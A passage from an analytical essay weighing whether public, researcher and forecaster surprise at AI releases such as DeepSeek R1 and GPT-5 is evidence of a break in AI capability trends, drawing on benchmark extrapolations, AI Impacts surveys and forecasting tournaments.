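DeepSeek's $6 million passes this test if the American model cost no more than about $48 million. Amodei said only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", which is consistent with passing but doesn't prove it. The result depends even more on the assumed rate. A 2020 paper from Amodei's team estimated the gain from better algorithms at 1.68-fold a year. At that rate the allowance shrinks from eightfold to about 3.4-fold, which lowers the limit on the American model's cost to about $20 million, and V3 would probably have beaten the trend. Amodei thinks 1.68 is much too low for 2025 because it leaves out better hardware and predates a speed-up in research. One public price comparison supports him. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and outscored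 it on almost every benchmark, at about a tenth of the price to users. That is a faster fall than fourfold a year, though in prices rather than training costs.

Extrapolating the cost trend shows no clear break, but this result depends on a guessed rate and an undisclosed cost. Both were supplied by the head of a rival company, who was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

Critics challenged other parts of the argument. *Anthropic CEO: is DeepSeek-R1 a revolution in AI?*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, accused Amodei of an unfair comparison. It said the Claude model that was better at coding than V3 was a later version of 3.5 Sonnet, not the original, which was 7 to 10 months older than V3. The post also proposed two curves, one for closed American models and one for open Chinese models, with the Chinese curve now catching up. In the comments on *Dario Amodei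 on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong reader asked why Amodei had said so little about R1-Zero, a sister model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) without first copying worked examples. The team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1.

The capability scores partly support the critics. R1 did not break the trend at the frontier, since it scored three ECI points below o1, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. But R1 was above the trend for models with downloadable weights. A line through the four models that set records in that group between May and December 2024 reaches about 132 on the day of R1's release. R1 scored 139, and even the bottom of its 90% interval, 135, is above the line. Four points are weak evidence of a trend, and the series was chosen after the fact because a critic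 suggested it. Still, somebody who followed open models closely had good reason to be surprised.

They should have been surprised in December, though. The best earlier open model that METR measured, Qwen2.5-72B, had a horizon of 5 minutes. V3, released on 26 December, reached 18 minutes, and R1 reached 27 in January, so about three quarters of the rise on a logarithmic scale came with V3. This fits Amodei's view that V3 was the real innovation and that R1 mostly repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. He suspected that R1 drew more attention because it was the first model to show users its chain of thought, the working it writes before answering, which OpenAI had hidden in o1. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, he also attributed the attention to people who had not been following the field and noticed it now because the company was Chinese.

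The public's surprise was therefore a roughly accurate signal about Chinese and open models, though a month late, but it was misleading if taken to mean that frontier AI had suddenly advanced. On chips, Amodei replied that companies spend their savings on training smarter models, so budgets had risen for years even as costs fell.

### GPT-5, August 2025

When GPT-5 launched, the public expected a break in the trend and did not see one. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), published by the news outlet Puck on launch day, described an industry that had shifted from giant leaps to incremental gains. It listed models that OpenAI had released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, none of which the company had thought worthy of the name GPT-5. Other commentators took the launch as a sign that progress was hitting a wall, but Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*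 blamed that story on expectations.

GPT-5 looks ordinary by both measures. Between September 2024 and June 2025, five reasoning models set ECI records. A straight line fitted to their scores reaches 150.8 on 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 was released. GPT-5 scored 150.0, a shortfall of about three weeks of progress, which is smaller than the typical scatter of the five models around the line.

Epoch AI used METR's time-horizon series to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4 and GPT-3. GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, while GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. The pace of growth was nearly the same, because GPT-5 arrived 877 days after GPT-4, and GPT-4 arrived 1,020 days after GPT-3. The horizon therefore doubled about every 197 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and about every 189 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* placed GPT-5 ahead of METR's curve of one doubling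 every seven months, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) suggested that recent progress might be faster than the long-term trend.

A pessimist could instead project from o3 with the faster doubling time of 118 days, which gives 177 minutes for GPT-5. Its measured horizon was 137 minutes, but the 95% interval runs from 67 to 271 minutes, so the shortfall is weak evidence that the trend had broken. Later results also counted against the theory that progress had hit a wall. Claude Opus 4.5, released less than four months after GPT-5, had a measured horizon more than twice as long.

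People seem to have been disappointed mostly because they compared GPT-5 with o3, not GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 24 ECI points above GPT-4 but only 3 above o3, which subscribers had been using since April. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months. When companies release models so often, each one can be on trend and still feel like a small step, but the name "GPT-5" led people to expect a large one.

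OpenAI also made GPT-5 the only choice in ChatGPT without warning, and relied on a router to send each question to either a faster or a more thorough model. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the router failed immediately and that OpenAI had to give paying users their old models back. These problems did not affect benchmarks run through the API.

Some public signals were positive. *AISN #61*, an AI safety newsletter, noted at the time that GPT-5 took first place on the text leaderboard of LMArena, where visitors vote between two answers without knowing which model wrote them. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford called the release a small step for intelligence but a giant leap for normal people. He found the model on par with rivals on a set of PhD-level science questions, behind Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, and in line with the trend on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.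 His assessment was much closer to the measurements than claims that AI progress had hit a wall.

Anyone who treated the amazement at ChatGPT as evidence of a break had to count the disappointment with GPT-5 as evidence against one, under the conservation rule. That is consistent, but it would have led them to expect progress to accelerate in late 2022 and stall in the second half of 2025, and neither happened.

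### What users notice that benchmarks miss

There is still a good case for listening to the public. Benchmarks mostly test what a computer can grade, and users notice problems that this kind of grading misses. When METR ran an AI agent on a few real software tasks, its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed manual review. A programmer who has to fix that code sees faults that the test score doesn't measure. OpenAI's 2026 release notes for ChatGPT similarly acknowledge problems of tone and relevance that "don't always show up in benchmarks" but affect whether the product is helpful or frustrating.

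People's behaviour is more persuasive than their statements. Fowler (2026) reports in *November Inflection* having written a last line of code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming, without realising at the time that it was the last. This is clearly a change, even without a stated expectation to compare it with. If many programmers stopped typing code in the same few months, the tools had become useful to them in a new way, regardless of how the ECI changed.

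People can misjudge even how useful a tool is to them, so their reports of time saved need to be checked against measured times. In a randomised trial of early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them faster.

Even if people are right that a product is useful, that doesn't establish a break in capability, because usefulness also depends on price, interface and reliability, and on how good a tool must be before it is worth using. ChatGPT was far more useful than the GPT-3.5 API, though the model had changed little. GPT-5 was more capable than o3, but its launch annoyed people who had lost a model they liked. Fowler credits Opus 4.5 together with Claude Code, the program that ran it, so even a real jump in what programmers could do that November might have come partly from Claude Code.

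Users' experience could be evidence about a trend if someone measured it the same way across many releases. For example, a software project could give each new model the same kinds of task in the same program and record how often the project's maintainers accept the code without changes. After a few years, the record would show a trend and the usual variation around it, and the maintainers could check whether a new release fell outside that range.

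## Researchers' surprise in surveys and laboratory statements

Knowing how fast scores have been rising keeps a person's expectations on the trend, and an AI researcher can understand how a system works without knowing this. It seems natural to give a researcher's astonishment at a release more weight than a user's first impression because researchers can read a technical report and tell a new training method from a bigger budget, which most users can't.

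The longest record of what researchers expected comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Four times since 2016, it has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals.

### What the surveys measure

The 2016 round had 352 respondents and the 2022 round had 738, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third round, held in October 2023. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six venues in 2022. They offered $50 and described the topic vaguely, so that strong opinions about AI would not determine who replied. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

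The main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A related question is when full automation of labour will be feasible, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions are about feasibility, whether or not anyone adopts the machines.

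Half the respondents name the years by which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half give probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's three answers, which gives that person's probability that the milestone arrives by year $t$, and then averages the curves of all $n$ people:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t).$$

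The headline date, usually called the median forecast, is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches 50%. Despite the name, it is the midpoint of the respondents' pooled uncertainty, and few of them may hold that view themselves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls, so the date depends partly on the analyst.

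### A thirteen-year shift in fourteen months

The headline forecast date for HLMI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but fell to 2047 in 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for full automation of labour fell from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys, and the shift could be read as a sign that researchers thought progress had sped up.

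The measurements don't support that reading. Neither model was ahead of the old pace, and Epoch AI's best estimate puts the later acceleration half a year after the survey closed, though its interval begins earlier. Researchers had probably underestimated the pace of progress for some time, and many of them raised their forecasts in 2023.

The thirteen-year shift is also smaller than it sounds. In the 2022 round, the pooled probability of HLMI was 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047. On that rough estimate, moving the 50% date from 2060 to 2047 means raising the probability for 2047 from a third to a half. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would justify that increase.

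If respondents had thought that all AI progress was now faster by some factor, every wait should have shrunk by the same proportion. Instead, researchers changed their forecasts most for HLMI and full automation, the milestones on which they had the least data. These were the two longest waits, and both fell by about a third. Counting from 2023, HLMI went from 37 years away to 24, and full automation from 141 to 93. Both rounds also asked about 32 concrete tasks, most of them less than ten years off. The forecasts for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. A cut of a third would have brought a task eight years away nearly three years closer.

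The wording of a survey question can change forecasts more than a year of AI developments does. In 2023, people who named years for given probabilities put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for given years put it 34 years away. The forecasts for HLMI and full automation were 69 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job. Opinion did move between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and wording can't explain the change, because AI Impacts used the same mix of wordings in both and even the slower 2023 answer of 34 years was sooner than the combined 2022 date. But if changes in wording that shouldn't matter can move the answers by 17 or 69 years, respondents can't have had firm expectations, and a result that contradicts a vague expectation is weak evidence about the trend.

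The respondents changed as well. The 2022 survey covered authors from two conferences and the 2023 survey covered six venues, so the surveys don't track the same people over time. This is less of a concern because Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences held opinions close to those of the rest. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others, but a rise of 20 percentage points in their share of the sample would move the date by only about two years. Non-response bias is harder to rule out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

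More seriously, the survey didn't ask respondents to look at a chart. They answered dozens of questions in about 15 minutes, and few are likely to have extrapolated a trend. Grace and colleagues describe them as experts in AI research, not in forecasting it, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable". She still thinks the guesses of many informed people are better than policymakers' unstated guesses. That is a fair reason to survey them, but it doesn't make their surprise good evidence that a trend has broken.

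One question in the 2023 round was close to a direct question about a break. Respondents said whether their area had progressed more in the second half of their time in it than in the first. Most thought it had, and their median time in the area was five years. But steady exponential growth would produce the same answer, since each year adds more than the one before.

### The mathematics forecast of December 2024

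AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in 2026, with 1,580 respondents. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, picks out its forecast for mathematics. The pooled date by which researchers expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. (The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each.)

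According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the wait was 21 months, about one-seventeenth of the roughly 29 years researchers had expected. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the researchers' forecast looks much too slow even if this solution fails.

The wording of the survey question makes this worse. AI Impacts, which keeps its wording nearly identical from round to round, asked in 2023 when AI could solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics". It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, in less than a year, build a system to do it. By that definition, the task may have been feasible before the solution appeared, perhaps even within a year of the survey.

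The 2023 respondents had put the same milestone 27 years away, in about 2050. The predicted date then slipped by four years over fourteen months in which AI improved a good deal. This is weak evidence, because each task in 2023 drew only around 250 estimates, and a pooled date so far off can easily move by a few years depending on who answers. But it suggests that researchers' forecasts for mathematics were not following any measurement of mathematical ability.

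We can't turn the miss into a surprisal, because we can't infer from a 50% date of 2054 what probability the respondents gave to 2026. Their answers varied widely, and some must have expected a solution much sooner. The choice of survey also matters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy, whose median gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040. That panel answered later, and "substantially help" is an easier test. Still, someone who consulted it would have been less surprised by the 2026 result than someone who consulted AI Impacts, though both would have been relying on expert forecasts.

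Todd finds that almost nobody, himself included, predicted the progress in mathematics, so researchers were not unusual in missing it. The result may well be evidence of a break, but people whose earlier forecasts were closer to the trend have to make that case.

### What researchers had predicted about language models

Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had surprised experts too. She had little record of what the experts had expected, because machine-learning researchers rarely register predictions. The best systematic evidence came from the AI Impacts surveys.

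The 2016 respondents' forecasts were reasonably accurate overall, but games and robotics advanced more slowly than they expected, while language and programming advanced faster. For example, they expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python around 2026, and it did so in 2021. Their surprise at language models in 2021 therefore came with some surprise at slow progress in robotics, which few people wrote about. Anyone who counted only the surprise at language models would have concluded that AI as a whole was ahead of expectations.

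The 2022 respondents did worse. A few months before ChatGPT's launch, they expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay or beat experts at answering factual questions that anyone could look up. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. Some respondents were probably forecasting an essay-writing ability they could already have tried, because programmers had access to the same basic models. An extrapolation that starts from last year's score fails in the same way.

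Cotra also collected what prominent researchers said afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural networks, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he and many others had been surprised by the "giant leap" of systems like ChatGPT. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had thought that anything remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away, described his reaction as a kind of terror. Hofstadter's case is useful because he stated his earlier view. Someone who expects human-like AI to take centuries will eventually be shocked even if progress is steady, and when that happens depends mostly on when the systems become good enough to impress him.

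However, Cotra found that after the shocks of 2022, researchers got better at predicting results on academic tests of the kind used in forecasting contests, at least among the few who made predictions. They still failed to predict broader abilities such as GPT-4's reasoning and programming. The improvement is some reason to give more weight to a researcher who has been wrong in public and corrected for it than to one who has never made a numerical forecast.

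### People who see the results first

By the time a leading laboratory releases a model, its researchers have had weeks or months to get used to it, as OpenAI's staff had with ChatGPT. Their reaction to the release is therefore nearly worthless as evidence. Their surprise at the first internal results would be more useful, but outsiders hardly ever learn about it.

Their forecasts are easier to check. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' expectations with 18 months of results up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress. AI experts were closer but also underestimated its pace. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

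At the slow end of that range, the leaders were wrong by a factor of three. That is a large error for anyone planning a budget, but small compared with the factor of 17 in the mathematics forecast, which was admittedly the researchers' worst miss.

The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger is much harsher in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It marks as missed Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site selects the most publicized predictions and grades each as a hit or a miss, so a forecast that comes true four months late counts the same as one that is wrong by decades. Todd's rule allows for lateness, but it is a summary judgement rather than a score computed from a fixed list.

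A deeper problem with giving the leaders credit is that anyone who always predicts fast progress will look good when progress is fast, as it was during Todd's 18 months. The Ledger includes an older forecast that failed badly. Geoffrey Hinton, then working partly at Google, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. To tell foresight from habitual optimism, we would also need leaders' forecasts from slow periods, or cases where they predicted that something would not happen soon.

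Private information should help most with short forecasts. Suppose a leader has seen a model that will reach the public in four months. Those four months make up most of a six-month forecast but only about a fifteenth of a five-year one. For the rest of the five years, the leader is extrapolating like everyone else, and with more reason to be hopeful. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that industry leaders expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the expert panel expected it later. Todd's rule of thumb comes from much shorter forecasts, so it can't settle that disagreement.

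Predictions of rapid progress help a company raise money and recruit staff. If its chief executive would make them however the research was going, they have a likelihood ratio of 1 and so aren't evidence either way. A laboratory head's admission that a new model is disappointing deserves close attention because, like a sceptic's conversion, it goes against what the speaker would be expected to say.

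But leaders may also have reasons to sound calmer than they are. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press to sound sensible. This is one person's account, and it concerns danger more than speed. If it is accurate, listeners who dismiss everything a laboratory says as marketing could be discounting statements that are already understated.

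How laboratory leaders spend their own money is harder to fake than what they say. A company that commits billions to computing capacity it will need only if models keep improving is betting that they will, although it may also be spending because it fears its rivals.

### Recognising a new method

The best argument for listening to researchers is that those who understand why a new method works may see a change coming before it shows up in an extrapolation. An extrapolation uses past scores, so it can't reflect a new method until that method has produced some. This argument has little to do with researchers' forecasting records.

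AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted how AI would perform by the end of 2025. During that period, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored 24% on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement, and people who answered afterwards forecast much higher scores.

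OpenAI had released its first reasoning model that September, so the method was public, but there were hardly any scores from which to project a trend. A researcher who understood that these models improve with more trial-and-error training and more time to think could have expected an unusually large gain. That is easy to say in hindsight, and we don't have a list of the researchers who said it at the time, along with the other methods they were equally excited about.

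In March 2025, Todd argued that four sources of progress, including reinforcement learning and longer thinking time, would keep working through 2028. So far they have, but his numerical forecasts were too low. He couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the new pace and the old one. Understanding the methods gave him a reason to expect the faster trend to continue, but he gave it too little weight.

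A single paper can also move a benchmark further than years of earlier work. When researchers introduced MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, the best model scored about 7%. They observed that larger models improved only slowly and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. In June 2022 one paper reported 50%. A trend line through the earlier published scores would have predicted a much lower score. Cotra notes that the paper also mentions an unpublished result of about 20%, so people with access to unpublished work would have seen a smaller jump than everyone else.

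Most promising methods don't change the trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in twenty does, and that a good researcher calls 70% of those breakthroughs, but also 10% of the rest. Out of 200 methods, the researcher would call 26 breakthroughs, of which 7 change the trend and 19 don't. A method the researcher calls a breakthrough therefore has a 27% chance of changing the trend, compared with 5% for promising methods in general. This is better evidence than any public reaction to a product, but the researcher is still wrong about most of the methods they praise.

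The listener can improve on those odds by asking for details. "This is incredible" could describe any good model. If a researcher says which obstacle a method removes and predicts which scores should rise next and by how much, others can check the claim within months. The ARC-AGI team's interest in R1-Zero was closer to such a claim than to ordinary amazement. If learning to reason without worked examples mattered as much as the team thought, later models trained the same way should improve fastest on problems where a computer can check the answer but nobody has written out the steps.

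## Forecasters' surprise in tournaments and panels

Researchers rarely record which methods they expected to matter, but people who enter forecasting tournaments have to give numerical forecasts before the result exists. We can then calculate how surprising the result was to them, and check whether extrapolating from the data they had at the time would have predicted it.

### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

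In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored about 7%, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level.

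The forecasters predicted that the record score on MATH would be 12.7% in June 2022, but it was 50.3%. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the record was 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% intervals. Their forecasts for the other two benchmarks, which tested computer vision, were much closer.

Low pay could explain some of this, since the prize money came to about $20 per person per question. So could Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. They could enter any range they liked, yet the 50.3% reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

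A trend line through the scores published by 2021, such as those in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), would also have missed the record MATH score. The Hypermind forecast of 12.7% already had the score nearly doubling in a year. The record came from Minerva, a Google model that combined several changes not reflected in the 2021 scores. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) goes through them one by one. Google trained the model further on mathematical text, prompted it to write out its reasoning, and took a vote among many attempted answers. The vote alone added almost 17 points.

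The history of other new benchmarks would have been a better guide. Scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year. That one case justifies a much wider range than the forecasters gave for MATH, though not a prediction of 50%.

The 2022 miss on MMLU is harder to judge because the forecasters had so little data to extrapolate from. The record was 43.9% in July 2020 and 48.9% that October. A straight line through those two scores reaches about 90% by June 2022, but two scores eleven weeks apart were not enough to make that line trustworthy.

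A year later, there were enough MMLU results to extrapolate a trend. Between July 2020 and March 2022, the record rose from 43.9% to 67.5%, or about 1.2 points a month. At that pace it would reach about 85% by June 2023, and the actual record, set by GPT-4, was 86.4%. Hypermind's median forecast for that date, made in July 2022, was only 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that a model combining the strengths of two existing ones would already score about 74%. The forecasters had seen MMLU scores exceed their range the year before, but they still predicted a lower score than a straight-line extrapolation would have given.

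Steinhardt did better, although in 2021 he had thought even Hypermind's MATH forecasts were aggressive. In July 2022 he spent an hour with his research group forecasting scores for June 2023. His medians were 73% for MATH and about 82% for MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the actual scores were 69.6% and 86.4%, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. Extrapolating the MATH trend gave 85%, but scores on a new benchmark usually rise more slowly after the first big gain, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace.

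Two results are a short record, and Steinhardt himself would have judged any ambiguous result on MATH. But he had written down his reasons, so he could check them as well as the totals. He found that he had listed most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that newer models would train on more data. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, did slightly better than he did.

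### Errors in both directions

Benchmarks are only one sign of AI progress. In 2019 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament with prize money and 111 questions about AI. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the combined forecasts on the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts were too low for progress on benchmarks, but too high for the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too high for economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that. Prieto found no evidence of bias across all the questions combined.

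These forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated it on chips and papers, so they weren't simply pessimistic about AI. Whether the field seemed to be outrunning expectations would depend on which of these results someone heard about. The two kinds of error don't cancel out, because some of the questions about chips and papers had little to do with AI capability. Prieto notes that the supercomputers in one set of questions mostly run numerical simulations, and that the number of papers posted in six months may depend on conference deadlines.

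The forecasts were also not very good. Their average log score, which rewards putting high probability near the true answer, was 0.70. Spreading the probability evenly over the whole allowed range scores zero, and Metaculus averages 2.17 across all its numerical questions. When a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, results would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. So when a result falls outside the range that forecasters like these gave, it is weaker evidence of a trend break than their percentages suggest.

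### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known test of superforecasters on AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, some superforecasters and the rest experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion and, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, made their last changes on 31 October 2022.

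By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI benchmarks or contests: MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The probabilities below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, are those each group gave to what happened. The bits are the corresponding surprisals.

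| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| MMLU | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| QuALITY | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |
| Average | 9.7% (3.7 bits) | 24.6% (2.2 bits) |

The Olympiad result was about as surprising to the superforecasters as five or six heads in a row from a fair coin. The experts were also surprised, though they had given it nearly four times the probability.

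If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two groups' probabilities:

$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 65.$$

That would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters'. But at least three of the results came from the same improvement in language models, so the true ratio is much lower. And across the whole tournament, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

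Their forecasts for climate technology may help to explain why. Both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate and less accurate on AI. If they do this generally, some of their surprise at an AI result comes from expecting slow change in any field.

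In their first answers on MATH, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score would exceed 55%. Minerva's score of 50.3% came out at about the time they were submitting those answers, and they raised their forecasts by the end of the tournament. Steinhardt suspects that some ran out of time to take Minerva into account, while the experts may have heard about it sooner.

The superforecasters had less excuse for being surprised by MMLU, because the record score had been rising steadily for two years. Extending the trend from March 2022 at 1.2 points a month gives a score within about a point of 100% by mid-2024. At three quarters of that pace, the slowdown Steinhardt assumed in his own forecast, the score would still be about 91%. In October 2022, while the tournament was still open, a model called Flan-PaLM scored 75.2%, within half a point of the original trend line. Yet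 the superforecasters' final answers gave only about a 5% chance of a score above roughly 90% in 2024.

*Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra's blog, gives an example of how the discussions could mislead people. Both groups ended up expecting the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million, while Cotra thought the figure would pass $1 billion by 2025. A commenter there who had looked up the details said the experts started much higher and came down after talking to the others. Because the participants spent months persuading one another, their forecasts are also closer to one independent report than to 169.

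The Olympiad forecast can't be properly checked against an extrapolated trend, because there was no series of AI scores at the contest. Forecasters were asked only whether and when an AI would win gold. The nearest measure was MATH, but its problems require a final answer and the Olympiad requires written proofs, so forecasters had to guess how far success at one would carry over to the other. After Minerva, the Metaculus community shortened its forecast for the gold medal from about ten years away to seven, which was still around four years too late.

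The age of the forecasts also matters. The 5.4 bits measure how surprising the gold medal was given what forecasters believed in October 2022. Someone who gave it a 2.3% chance then had almost three years to update, and may have given it even odds by June 2025. Citing the XPT figures as evidence of a sudden jump in 2025 therefore treats three years of progress as one event.

Tournaments can also lose forecasts from their best-informed entrants. One entrant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest declined to forecast MMLU because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did.

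### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest survey, whose results Epoch AI later reviewed, asked for forecasts only about a year ahead. AI Digest recruited most of the respondents through X and its newsletter, so they already followed AI closely. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Nearly three quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less.

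The survey covered five benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 1 matches human experts. SWE-bench Verified tests the repair of real software, Cybench uses problems from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer use. FrontierMath, described above, tests advanced mathematics. A few weeks after the survey closed, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gave statistical projections for January 2026 on three of these benchmarks, which provide a check on the survey's forecasts. Where it gives two figures, the higher one assumes that developers work harder to get good results from each model.

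| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Statistical projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 54% or 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 55% or 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | none | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | none | 40.7% |

The large miss was on Cybench, where forecasts were off by 20 points. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some had argued that the benchmark was hard without extrapolating its scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because those could attract scrutiny.

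Extrapolating the trend would not have made the respondents right. The statistical projection gave 66% at best, only four points above the median respondent, and its creators had warned that it did not allow for models spending much more computing time on each problem. On RE-Bench, the respondents were almost exactly right, while the projection was far too low. People who expected reasoning models to do well on tasks with quick feedback had good reason to forecast above the trend there.

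Most forecasters may have allowed for a result even when the median forecast missed it. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On Cybench, 70% of the 130 valid ranges contained the actual score of 82%, so most of those who gave a range had allowed for it, though the share was somewhat below the 80% it should have been. On RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the share was about 87%, so the ranges were slightly too wide.

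The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly because two opposite errors offset each other. Respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3 were around 30% too low, while those who answered afterwards were around 10% too high. The Epoch AI reviewer also forecast too high, having thought a score of 75% by the end of the year was reasonable, and attributed the mistake to reading too much into o3's sudden gain. The respondents who saw o3 were right to raise their forecasts, but they slightly overestimated how typical its gain was of later progress.

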